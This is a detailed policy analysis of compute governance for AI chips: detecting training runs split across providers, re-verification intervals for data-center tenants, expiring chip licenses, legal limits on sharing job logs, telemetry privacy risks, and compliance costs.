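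Seferis and Fist argued in a 2025 working paper, *Detecting compute structuring*, that authorities can detect runs divided in this way. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the argument depends on each provider's ability to recognize training on its own chips. The experiments suggest that providers can recognize undisguised training, and disguised training on a few chips in one machine. They do not yet show that providers can recognize a well-disguised run across thousands of chips. If each of three providers had a 43 percent chance of recognizing its part, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only about 8 percent of the time. The errors may not be independent, since a disguise that fooled one classifier might well fool the others, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

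After recognizing the parts, someone still has to establish that three training jobs under three customer names belong to one run. A shared owner in the KYC files would be the clearest link. Timing could help, since one job would end shortly before the next began. The logs could also record fingerprints of the model at the start and end of each job. If the model that left the first provider had the same fingerprint as the one that arrived at the second, the connection would be hard to deny. However, any change to the file in between would break the match.

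Seferis and Fist's conclusion is therefore plausible for very large runs, if providers share enough information. Each third of the run would occupy 32,500 H100s for a month, and an authority would have few customers of that size to compare. Smaller parts would be less conspicuous, but the run would be harder to coordinate. A developer that wanted to use 32,500 H100s at once would need 43 providers to keep each at or below 12 million TPP, and the sites would have to exchange training data over much slower connections than those inside a cluster.

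FlexHEGs could make comparing the logs unnecessary, because their receipts would travel with the model. When the partly trained model reached the second provider, its receipts would already show the operations performed at the first, and the second provider's processors would add their own. But if any provider used ordinary chips, the record would be missing the operations performed there.

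## How often access should be re-verified

Even if every provider kept complete logs and an authority could combine them, the logs would show who ran each job but not whether that company still qualified for the chips. A tenant can pass its KYC checks in January, come under a new parent company in March and start a large training run in April. The operator may not notice the change of ownership until its next scheduled check, unless something prompts it to check sooner.

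No current US rule sets an interval for rechecking a data center's tenants. BIS issued rules in 2024 and 2025 that set dates for related reports, but it withdrew those rules in November 2026. Operators and their suppliers therefore have to choose an interval themselves.

### Four things that change at different speeds

Recertification can cover a tenant's ownership and list status, its staff and credentials, the location of the chips, and how the tenant uses them. The timings in the table are suggestions, not legal requirements, and are based on how quickly each item can change and how much it costs to check.

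| Subject | Change to catch | Suggested timing |
|---|---|---|
| List status | BIS adds the tenant to the Entity List | Every day |
| Ownership and control | A Shanghai company buys the tenant | Before a sale closes, and about every three months for large tenants |
| Staff and credentials | An engineer leaves but keeps a working key | On departure, with a monthly review of accounts that can start large jobs |
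| Location | Someone moves the chips to another country | Daily, at unpredictable times |
| Use | The tenant adds chips or starts a very large job | Continuously, with a review before the largest jobs |

List status and ownership belong in the same customer file but need re-checking on different schedules. BIS can list a company overnight, and software can compare a few hundred names with the new list in seconds. Ownership usually changes more slowly, and tracing it through several holding companies can take an investigator days.

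An annual review of everything would not suit any of these subjects well. The operator might learn of a new listing 11 months late, and would repeat expensive ownership research on companies that had not changed.

### Calendar reviews, triggers and continuous screening

A calendar review happens on a set date, whatever the customer has done. It can catch changes that nobody reported, and an auditor can easily confirm that it happened, but a customer that knows the date can plan around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, contained a limit with this weakness. It barred certain preapproved American companies from placing more than half of their AI computing power abroad, but measured the share only on 1 February and 1 August. A company could have exceeded the limit in March and dropped back below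 it by the end of July.

A triggered review follows an event, such as a takeover, a new director or a large order for more chips. It can happen within days, but only if someone notices or reports the event. The ownership trigger should be well below the legal limit. A review when a Chinese investor owns 10 percent of a tenant gives the operator time to ask about board seats and further purchases. If the operator waits until the investor owns 50 percent, it may have to act the same day.

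The AI Diffusion Rule set a very low trigger of this kind by requiring preapproved companies to tell BIS about ownership stakes held by companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. For a company traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or an allied country, BIS exempted only stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower.

Continuous screening uses software to check customers against restricted-party lists and the chips' activity against the contract. It is fast and cheap, but it detects only what its databases list or its sensors record. Daily screening would have missed Megaspeed until BIS listed it, whereas a trigger based on the company's rapid growth would have flagged it much sooner.

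An operator can use screening to check lists and usage, triggers to respond to events it can see or require customers to report, and calendar reviews to find what both have missed. Calendar reviews work better if the operator varies their dates.

### The intervals in the withdrawn rules

Under the Data Center Validated End-User program, BIS approved foreign data centers in advance so that suppliers could ship chips to them without a license for each sale. Applicants had to agree to inspections and describe their security, their monitoring and the computing power each use would need. The program's text in the Federal Register (2024) required reports twice a year, due on 15 July for January through June and on 15 January for the previous July through December.

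Each report had to include an inventory of the chips, the dates they arrived, a description of how the data center was using its computing power, and a list of current customers with a description of their use. BIS could compare two reports to find missing chips or a customer that had grown unexpectedly. These descriptions were much less detailed than job logs, but data centers had to account regularly for use as well as hardware.

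Six months is a long gap for this purpose. BIS might not have learned of a tenant that arrived on 2 January until 15 July, 194 days later. A tenant that arrived in January and left in May might never have appeared, because the operator only had to list its current customers.

The program dealt with this partly by requiring companies to report any material change promptly, since BIS treated the information in an application as a statement that remained in force. A new controlling owner would presumably have counted as a material change. The text did not define "promptly" or say whether one new tenant would count.

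The AI Diffusion Rule revised the program in January 2025. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could get approval for many countries at once, while other companies had to get it one country at a time. BIS also dropped the descriptions of use from the half-yearly reports and required only the second group to keep listing their customers.

The rule added other deadlines, which the table compares with those of the 2024 program and the remote access rule.

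| Requirement | Timing | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 program: inventory, customers and use | 15 January and 15 July | Missing chips, new customers, changed uses |
| 2024 program: material changes | Promptly | A new owner or another change that affects approval |
| AI Diffusion Rule: chips at each site | 1 February and 1 August | Chips that the operator lost, moved or resold |
| AI Diffusion Rule: unmet conditions | At any time | Breaches that the operator noticed |
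| AI Diffusion Rule: outside security assessment | Every year | Security that had weakened |
| AI Diffusion Rule: moves between countries | 60 days in advance | Transfers that BIS might want to stop |
| Remote access rule: certain shipments to five countries | Every month | Unexpected buyers or a rapid build-up of chips |

The advance notice requirement applied to companies with approval for many countries. It was the only requirement in the table that let BIS act before a change took place. An operator could similarly require tenants to give 60 days' notice before they are sold, although the parties to a confidential takeover may resist telling the operator.

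The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required preapproved data centers to carry out "ongoing monitoring" of compliance and keep the records for five years. A separate security condition required them to "generate logs and other records of usage". This came closer to a job log than the half-yearly reports did, but BIS did not specify what the logs should contain. Data centers had until 15 January 2026 to comply with that condition, but BIS announced eight months earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether the conditions worked.

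The AI Diffusion Rule also shortened most licenses for advanced chips from the usual four years to one. The license period limited when a supplier could ship. Buyers did not have to renew the license to keep using chips that had already arrived, so the shorter period did not amount to annual recertification.

### Monthly reports from suppliers

The monthly reports in the remote access rule are the only recurring reports still in force among these requirements. They cover only shipments that go to the five higher-risk countries, such as Malaysia, and rely on the exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. A supplier that obtains a license for a shipment doesn't need to report it, because the shipment doesn't rely on the exemption.

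The delay before BIS receives the information depends on the transaction date. A supplier that shipped on 30 November 2026 had to report on 1 December, but one that shipped a day later has until 4 January 2027, the first business day of the new year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for less frequent reports in other areas. Its *Special Reporting and Notification* rules require half-yearly reports on certain exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on arms and sensitive technology. Those reports do not cover reexports, but the new ones do, because the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, according to Morrison Foerster.

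Monthly reporting could help BIS notice a newly formed American company that suddenly buys thousands of chips in Malaysia, but it would be much less useful for catching later changes. If a Chinese group bought that company after its last delivery, the supplier would have no new shipment to report. The data center might then need a license, but BIS might not learn of the takeover unless the data center applied for one.

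The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal would have required annual certification of a provider's procedures, and the Chip Security Act would permit periodic audits of chips, but neither sets an interval for rechecking a tenant.

### How banks and federal agencies set intervals

US banks must continuously monitor accounts for suspicious transactions, but they don't have to update every customer's file on a fixed schedule. FinCEN's customer due diligence rule requires them to update information according to risk, for example when monitoring reveals a possible change of owner. Banks commonly review high-risk customers every year and others every few years.

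Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, firms must update customer information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. These reviews are meant to catch outdated documents and ownership changes, while transaction monitoring catches unusual account use between reviews.

A tenant with thousands of controlled chips would belong in the higher-risk group, but even a year between checks may be too long. When a problem is discovered late, a bank can sometimes trace or freeze the money, but an operator cannot recover a trained model that the tenant has already copied.

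Federal computer systems use shorter intervals for staff access. FedRAMP is the US government's security program for cloud services. At the highest of its three main levels, its Revision 5 standard calls for monthly reviews of privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators, and reviews of other accounts every six months. The reviews are meant to find people who have left or changed jobs but kept their access. The Bureau of Industry and Security drew on the same standard for the annual security assessment in the AI Diffusion Rule.

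By analogy, an operator could review accounts monthly if they can start a job on thousands of chips, and twice a year otherwise. Even with monthly reviews, a former employee could misuse a key for up to a month, so the operator would still need to remove access as soon as someone leaves.

### A simple model of the interval

A small calculation illustrates what the choice of interval depends on. Its figures are invented, and the harm in particular cannot be measured precisely.

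Suppose each review costs c dollars and the operator repeats it every T years. A customer has a yearly chance λ of becoming ineligible, and undetected access causes harm worth h dollars a year. If the change is equally likely on any day, it goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The expected yearly cost per customer is therefore:

cost = c/T + λhT/2

The first term is the cost of the reviews, which falls as they become less frequent. The second is the expected harm, which rises. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal:

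T = √(2c/λh)

With c = $5,000, λ = 0.02 and h = $10 million, T is √0.05, or about 0.22 years. That is about 82 days.

| Interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Expected yearly harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $60,000 | $8,330 | $68,330 |
| 82 days | $22,360 | $22,360 | $44,720 |
| Three months | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Six months | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| One year | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

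The exact interval matters less than its rough size. Re-verifying every three months costs almost the same as every 82 days, while re-verifying once a year costs more than twice as much. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. If the true harm were four times as high, the best interval would halve to about 41 days.

The same formula gives different intervals for different customers. The best interval is about 2.2 years for a small tenant whose misuse would cause $100,000 of harm a year, and about eight days for one whose misuse could cause $1 billion. An operator could not sensibly repeat a full ownership investigation every eight days, so it would need continuous screening and its own staff monitoring that customer.

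Alerts lengthen the interval because they catch some changes before the next review. If they catch a share a of changes immediately, the formula becomes:

T = √(2c/(λh(1 − a)))

Alerts that catch half of all changes extend the interval from 82 to 115 days. If they catch three-quarters, the interval doubles to 163 days and the expected yearly cost halves to about $22,360. The alerts would then be worth buying if they cost less than about $22,360 per customer a year.

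But alerts are most likely to miss the changes that someone has tried to hide. If the 25% of changes that alerts miss are, on average, twice as harmful as changes overall, they account for half of the expected harm, and the best interval is 115 days instead of 163. An operator should not review access less often just because its software generates many correct but unimportant alerts.

The model also assumes that a review always finds the problem. If each review instead has an independent 50 percent chance of finding it, the average delay rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals, and the best interval falls to 47 days. More frequent reviews would not help if every review missed the problem for the same reason. An operator that looked only at Megaspeed's formal shareholders would probably have reached the same reassuring answer every month. The operator would have done better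 to spend the money on one thorough review of who controlled the company.

### Training runs that fit between reviews

The formula treats harm as spread evenly over the year, but much of the harm from a training run may come when the developer obtains the finished model. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI computing as thousands of chips running for several months. A company could start and finish a run of that length between annual reviews.

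In the earlier example, 32,500 H100s need 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a tenant becomes ineligible on a random day and starts that run at once, the chance that a review falls within the next 90 days is 25 percent with annual reviews and 49 percent with half-yearly reviews.

An 82-day interval guarantees a review during the 90-day run. The first review would take place after 41 days on average, when the tenant had completed about 46 percent of the work. But it might come as late as day 82, and the operator would need several more days to investigate. A tenant that knew the schedule could start the day after a review and train for almost 82 days before the next one. If reviews were quarterly, 91 days apart, it could finish the run between them.

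A check before each very large job deals with this better than more frequent calendar reviews. The operator would confirm the owner, the declared purpose and any outside client before releasing the chips. It would then screen the tenant daily and repeat the check if the job grew or ran longer than planned. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have similarly required a new assessment before each use on that scale.

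This is easiest when the provider runs the scheduler. A tenant that rents whole machines can start a job without asking, so the provider would need a lease that requires advance notice. The provider could also monitor power use and network traffic for unannounced runs.

### Licenses that expire on the chip

An operator can stop a tenant by revoking its credentials or disconnecting its servers. BIS has no comparable power over a foreign operator that ignores a failed review, because even an Entity List designation leaves the operator's existing chips working.

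Expiring chip licenses would change this. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused license from a regulator. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator requests a license for a particular chip.
2. The regulator checks whether the operator still qualifies and signs a license for a limited amount of use.
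3. The operator loads the license, and the chip's firmware verifies the signature and confirms that the license is new.
4. The chip counts its use in protected memory and stops when the allowance runs out.

The chip does not need a permanent internet connection, because the operator can deliver the license as a file. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add the feature to some existing chips within about a year, and that public documents suggest the H100 has the necessary security features. Someone with physical access might still defeat the feature, although repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult.

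In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) examine the same approach and consider whether BIS could exempt chips with such features from classes 3A090 and 4A090. A manufacturer would then have a commercial reason to include the features, since it could sell the chips to more customers.

A license limits what a company can do after it becomes ineligible. If the regulator renews a 90-day allowance the day before a takeover, the new owner can still use the chips for almost 90 days, long enough for the example run. With a 30-day allowance, the owner could complete only about a third of that run. Measuring the allowance in computing work instead of days would make the limit more exact, but a company could leave chips idle and save the allowance for later.

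Shorter licenses have to be renewed more often, which creates more chances for a renewal to fail. If the regulator's signing system failed on the day that 1,000 licenses expired, the operator could lose all 1,000 chips, including those that served hospitals or other customers with no connection to the review. If operators had to renew 10 days before a license expired, an outage of up to 10 days would do no harm. Staggered expiry dates would also prevent all the chips from stopping together, although a large training run can halt if even a few of its chips stop.

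More frequent renewal also makes mistaken refusals more common. Suppose a regulator wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of renewal requests, and each request is independent. An honest operator would face about a 2 percent chance of at least one mistaken refusal each year with quarterly renewals, 6 percent with monthly ones and 23 percent with weekly ones. Early renewal would also help with this, because the operator could get the error corrected before the chips stopped.

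Being able to refuse a license renewal gives the regulator power over computers in another country. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification technology that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For chip licenses, two independent bodies could each hold part of the signing authority. But if both had to sign every renewal, either could stop the chips by refusing. Renewing licenses automatically unless both bodies agreed to refuse would be safer, but it would make it harder to stop an operator that one of them wanted to protect.

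A chip license also doesn't reveal a change of tenant unless the regulator asks about tenants at each renewal. A dishonest operator could name a European customer, obtain the license and rent the chip to someone else. The regulator would still need KYC files and job logs to detect this.

### After a failed review

The withdrawn rules gave BIS several ways to respond to a data center that no longer met its conditions. The Federal Register text of the 2024 program let BIS revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. The AI Diffusion Rule also let BIS revoke approval in one country or worldwide and refuse further chips. Neither text specified what a data center should do about one tenant that failed its review.

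The response should depend on what the review found. An operator could write terms like these into its leases:

| Finding | Access during the investigation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Documents are late, with no other warning sign | Current jobs continue, but the tenant gets no more chips | Suspension after 14 days without an answer |
| A name may match a restricted list | The tenant may not start large jobs or export finished models | A decision within three days |
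| The tenant has become a covered company | No more than 12 million TPP unless BIS has granted a license | A license application or an end to the lease |
| The tenant lied about its owners | Suspension at once | Termination unless an appeal succeeds |

A grace period in a contract does not suspend the operator's legal obligations. The remote access rule's 90-day deadline covers data centers that served covered companies before the rule was published, so it does not help an operator whose tenant is bought by a Chinese company in 2027. This is another reason to require notice before a sale closes, so that the operator could reduce the tenant's capacity on the day of the takeover or ask BIS for a license in advance.

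Reducing capacity may bring a tenant under the threshold without slowing its training run much. A tenant with 1,000 H100s would have to give up 243 to stay below 12 million TPP. If its run had 20 days left, it could finish in about 26 days on the remaining 757. Staying under the threshold for one company might not be enough, so the operator would also have to check whether the tenant used more than half of the data center and how much other covered companies were using.

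A tenant that refuses to answer needs different treatment from one that has lost a document. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear agreements can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A lease could also make refusal a violation, which would let the operator suspend access without first proving who owned the tenant.

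The operator can ask the tenant to save a copy of the model and pause a run in progress. If the tenant is cleared, the run can restart from the saved copy with little work lost. But at about $1.60 per chip per hour, the estimated price in Tencent's lease, 1,000 idle H100s would cost $38,400 a day. Letting the run continue during a 10-day investigation would give the tenant another third of a 30-day run.

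When the evidence is weak, the operator could let the run continue but block the tenant from copying the model out of the data center. This would avoid delaying the run over a false alarm, while still keeping the finished model from the tenant if the alarm proved true. The block fails if the tenant has been sending saved copies abroad every night. It also requires control over the network and storage, and a clear contractual right to hold the files. According to the National Law Review, the remote access rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of advanced models. That control might have supported such a restriction in some cases.

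A suspended tenant should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Many mistakes will be simple, such as confusing two people with the same name or relying on an old register entry that shows a former owner, and the operator can correct these within days. But only the government can remove a company from the Entity List, so the operator cannot settle a dispute over whether BIS was right to list it.

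Under the 2024 program, a company that failed to obtain preapproval could still seek ordinary export licenses. An operator could use a similar safeguard for borderline tenants by moving them from automatic renewal to individual approval of each large job. It could then keep serving a legitimate business while it waited for better evidence about the owner.

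## Privacy, security and compliance costs

Even tenants that pass every review give their provider information they would not want a competitor to read. Customer files contain owners' names and home addresses, job logs show when a company trained its models, and some detailed measurements can expose the text a model processed. Collecting and protecting this information also costs money, and the burden falls unevenly on large and small providers.

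### What a reader of the records could learn

| Record | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Customer file | Who owns the customer, where the owners live, and who does business with whom |
| Capacity record | How much hardware a developer has and roughly what it pays |
| Job log | When each training run started and ended, how large it was and what it was for |
| Basic telemetry | Whether a chip is training a model and how hard it is working |
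| Very detailed measurements | A model's design and, in some cases, its weights or its users' text |

A rival that obtained the log of the 90-day run on 32,500 H100s described earlier could estimate the run at 10^26 operations and, at $1.60 per chip per hour, its cost at about $112 million. The end date would suggest when the developer planned to release the model. If the log linked restarts to the original run, the rival could also see how often the training had failed.

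Customer files are also sensitive because they can reveal who owns a company. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain name companies, wrote that providers rarely ask who a customer's beneficial owners are, and that private companies often treat this information as confidential. For example, a startup might not want its cloud provider to know that a competitor had bought a quarter of its shares.

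### Whether telemetry can reveal text

Rahman and Tajdari describe their monitor's nine readings a second as privacy-preserving because the monitor never opens the customer's code, data or model weights. But someone may still be able to reconstruct text from a signal that contains none.

Many language models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested whether someone could recover the text from the router's selections alone.

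Researchers ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 100 million tokens of web text. The model has 24 layers, each of which selects four of its 32 experts for each token. The researchers recorded these selections and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from them. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second model recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly. A simpler program that examined each token's selections separately recovered 63.1 percent.

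The attack works because the expert selections contain far more information than is needed to identify a token. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so each layer's choice can carry about 15 bits, and all 24 layers together can carry up to 363. The choices overlap, and the researchers' measurements reduce this limit to 206 bits.

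Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the selections from every layer, along with sample text and selections from the same kind of model. They did not extract the selections from a chip's power use or measure how well the attack works on long documents. But other researchers have inferred selections from a chip's performance counters. Random errors in the selections made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp therefore advise companies to protect records of the selections as carefully as the text.

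Despite the finding, basic telemetry is very unlikely to expose conversations. If each of the nine readings carried 10 bits, they would provide 90 bits a second, enough to identify about five tokens, while a busy chip can process thousands of tokens a second. Basic telemetry can still expose the timing and scale of a rival's work.

Faster or more detailed measurements of a chip call for more caution because they can reveal more about the model running on it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's power supply 10 million times a second, and they cite attacks that recovered model designs and weights from physical signals. An auditor may not need that much detail, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A probe that immediately discarded the other readings would leave less for a thief to steal, but they did not test how much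 private information the remaining readings would reveal.

More detailed software measurements can also be very slow. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system, WAVE, that uses 24 performance counters to identify model families during inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-day job would take 13 to 54 days. A rule or contract that requires telemetry should therefore specify which readings are permitted and how often the operator may take them. A general right to collect "telemetry" could cover anything from a temperature reading to a record of expert selections.

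### Legal limits on giving records to the government

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect customer information held by communications companies (Morrison Foerster, 2024). The Act generally bars companies that offer remote computing to the public from giving customer records to a government agency without legal process, such as a subpoena or court order.

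The legal process the government needs to obtain a customer's records depends on the type of record. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as the customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment. Other customer records usually require a court order based on specific facts, and the contents of files or messages generally require a warrant. In a job log, the company name and the start and end times might count as basic details. The chip identifiers, estimated FLOP and declared purpose would probably require a court order.

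In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs without a subpoena or court order. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that this conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, so the objection did not come only from opponents of surveillance.

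Privacy groups and industry largely agreed with them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) wrote that complying with the reporting duty would "compel violations" of the act. The software industry association SIIA (2024) pointed out that the reports would include basic subscriber details that the government can obtain only through legal process. BSA, another software group, asked the department to rewrite the duty to avoid the conflict.

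The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could ask for consent in its lease. If every provider had to demand consent, a customer might object that its consent was not voluntary. The act also lets a provider give a private company records other than the contents of communications. This makes the remote access rule easier to reconcile with the act, because a data center abroad gives its KYC information to a chip supplier, and BIS obtains it from the supplier.

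Constitutional protection depends on whose rights are at stake. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment protection for the bank's own records of his account. The same rule would probably apply to a tenant and its provider's job log. The Court made an exception for long-term phone location records in 2018, but a log of a company's training runs is much less personal.

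The provider has a stronger claim. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a request before a neutral decision-maker. Hotels still had to keep the registers. In 2019, a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on their hosts every month. But in 1974 the Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions.

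These cases suggest that Congress could require American providers to keep job logs, and probably to report very large jobs. A law that let BIS read any log at any time would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Foreign operators with data centers abroad would generally have no Fourth Amendment claim.

Trade-secret law mostly governs what happens after the government has the records. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and ECRA has its own confidentiality rules, but neither stops BIS from asking for the information. When a supplier such as Nvidia collects records, the operator needs a confidentiality agreement, because a company that shares a secret without one may lose legal protection for it.

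Foreign law can pull in the opposite direction from a US request. Suppose BIS asks a data center in Finland for its customer files and job log:

- The files contain personal data, such as owners' birth dates. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an order from a foreign authority is not enough by itself to justify sending such data abroad. The operator needs a treaty or another legal ground.
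- The job log may contain no personal data, but the EU Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining other data held in the EU if this would conflict with European or national law.
- A customer's parent in Shanghai may hold the shareholder agreements. China's Data Security Law bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and the parent might cite that law to refuse.

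BIS treats missing know-your-customer information as a red flag, so the operator may have to drop a customer that withheld the information to obey its own country's law.

### The surveillance objection

The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, objected that cloud companies would have to record every user's location and personal details to find out which users were foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that law-abiding people have good reasons not to want to be watched, especially under repressive governments. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned of harm to civil society organizations and marginalized people.

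These groups were criticizing the 2024 proposal, which could have covered someone renting a small server for a blog. A scheme limited to the largest users, such as Egan and Heim's, would have avoided most of this problem, because small customers rent far fewer than 758 H100s.

The objection still applies in part to the remote access rule, because its KYC checks have no minimum customer size. A data center with one large tenant and 5,000 small ones may therefore have to investigate all of them.

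A fixed threshold can also cover more people over time. At $1.60 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $29,000 for a day, which a university laboratory could afford. As chips improve, smaller clusters will cross the same threshold. Similarly, the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions at US banks was not adjusted for inflation in its first five decades, so it gradually covered more ordinary payments. Regularly revising the computing threshold would help, as would banning the use of the records for unrelated purposes such as immigration enforcement.

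### Ways to limit exposure

Regulators and providers can keep most records private in several ways, but each gives investigators less to work with.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the log and opens it on request | Every entry that nobody requests | Speed, and the chance to notice links between providers |
| Reports only above a threshold | Small customers and jobs | Large projects split into small parts |
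| Hashed entries | Names and details, until the provider reveals them | The ability to search the log |
| An independent auditor | The full records, which only the auditor reads | Direct access to the evidence |
| Cryptographic proofs | Almost everything except the answer to one question | Leads on any other question |

If the provider keeps the log, BIS has to know which customer or period to ask about. That works well after an incident but poorly for discovering that three customers at three different providers are really one company. The provider also learns from each request whom BIS is investigating, and a dishonest provider could warn the customer.

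Hashed entries give little privacy if the hash is computed from a company's name or registration number alone. Company registers are public, so a spy could hash the details of every company registered in Singapore and look for matches in seconds. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Two providers would then have different hashes for the same customer, so BIS could not use the hashes to find shared customers.

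An auditor can look for shared customers without giving their names to BIS. But an operator that chooses and pays its own auditor may favor a lenient one. BIS could assign the auditor and still make the operator pay. An auditor that served 20 providers would also hold confidential information from all of them.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let an operator show that covered companies have access to less than 12 million TPP without naming any customer. The proof would confirm the calculation but not the data behind it. If the operator had wrongly recorded Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as Singaporean-owned, the proof would still be valid even though its conclusion was false.

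For now, the most practical arrangement is for the provider to keep the full log, send a daily fingerprint of it to an auditor, and report only very large jobs to BIS, which could use legal process to obtain the rest. The provider would find it hard to rewrite old entries secretly, and the government would not receive a running record of every customer's work. Investigators would still be slow to detect a project spread over several providers.

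### Logs and monitoring software as targets

A single government database of all large training jobs would be very attractive to foreign spies because it would show which companies were training the largest models, where, and on how many chips. US officials learned in 2024 that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of American telephone companies, reportedly including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. Access to those systems could have shown the hackers whom the government was watching.

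Leaving the logs with providers avoids creating one central target for attackers but creates many smaller ones, some with weaker security. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that providers would need new secure systems to store sensitive information for years after customers had left. It also cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that identity checks could increase demand for stolen identities. ITIF, a technology policy institute, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would divert staff and money from stopping attacks.

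A provider's employees can misuse records they already have access to. The risk is greater if the provider also competes with its customers, as Google does when it rents computing power to other AI developers while training its own models. The provider can keep the list that matches customer numbers to company names in a separate system and record every search of it. Someone who stole only the job log would then see that customer 0417 had trained a large model, but not which company that was.

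Monitoring software brings another risk because it has to run on the servers it watches. The Fleet Intelligence agent is open-source and read-only (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026), but operators still have to check, at installation and after each update, that the installed program matches the published code. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

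Accidental software defects can also do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Even if monitoring software has read-only access, a defect could still interrupt a server. Operators should test each update on a few machines before installing it on a cluster in the middle of a training run.

### Fear of remote shutdown

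In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged risks of "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It asked Nvidia to explain and provide evidence.

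In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. Later that year, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software of this kind that customers could choose to install.

Nvidia partly changed this position on 30 November 2026 by making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company also said it would apply the remote access rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. Nvidia is creating a team to assess the national security risks of its products, services and customers.

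Nvidia now requires a tool that serves US government audits, and Chinese officials could cite this change as support for their suspicions. However, the company has not endorsed remote shutdown, and the tool cannot switch off a chip because it only reads data.

A buyer in Indonesia has reason for concern even without a kill switch. The readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so US authorities could seek them from Nvidia without contacting the Indonesian operator. Operators can also inspect the agent's code but not all of a chip's firmware. Proposed chips that stop working without a valid license would give buyers a much more concrete reason to fear shutdown, because it would be an intended function.

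### Published cost estimates

Most published figures concern the 2024 proposal for cloud companies. The Commerce Department estimated that the proposal would affect up to 1,837 providers and resellers and cost them up to $170 million a year, according to Data Breach Today. If both upper estimates were right, the average would be about $92,500 per company per year.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered this far too low. The table compares the department's assumptions, as the coalition reported them, with the coalition's own evidence.

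| Item | Commerce Department | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one customer check | $39 | $500 to $4,500, based on banks |
| Time for one check | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days, based on banks |
| Running the program | 330 hours a year | At most banks, a team of 500 to 3,000 employees |
| Initial setup at a smaller company | Not fully counted | At least a year of engineering and upward of $1 million |

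Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Twenty minutes might be enough to check one person's passport, but not to trace a company's ownership through two holding companies and a foreign fund. The bank figures come from a survey by Fenergo, which sells KYC software and benefits if manual checks look expensive. Global banks also have far more customers than a data center that rents out large clusters.

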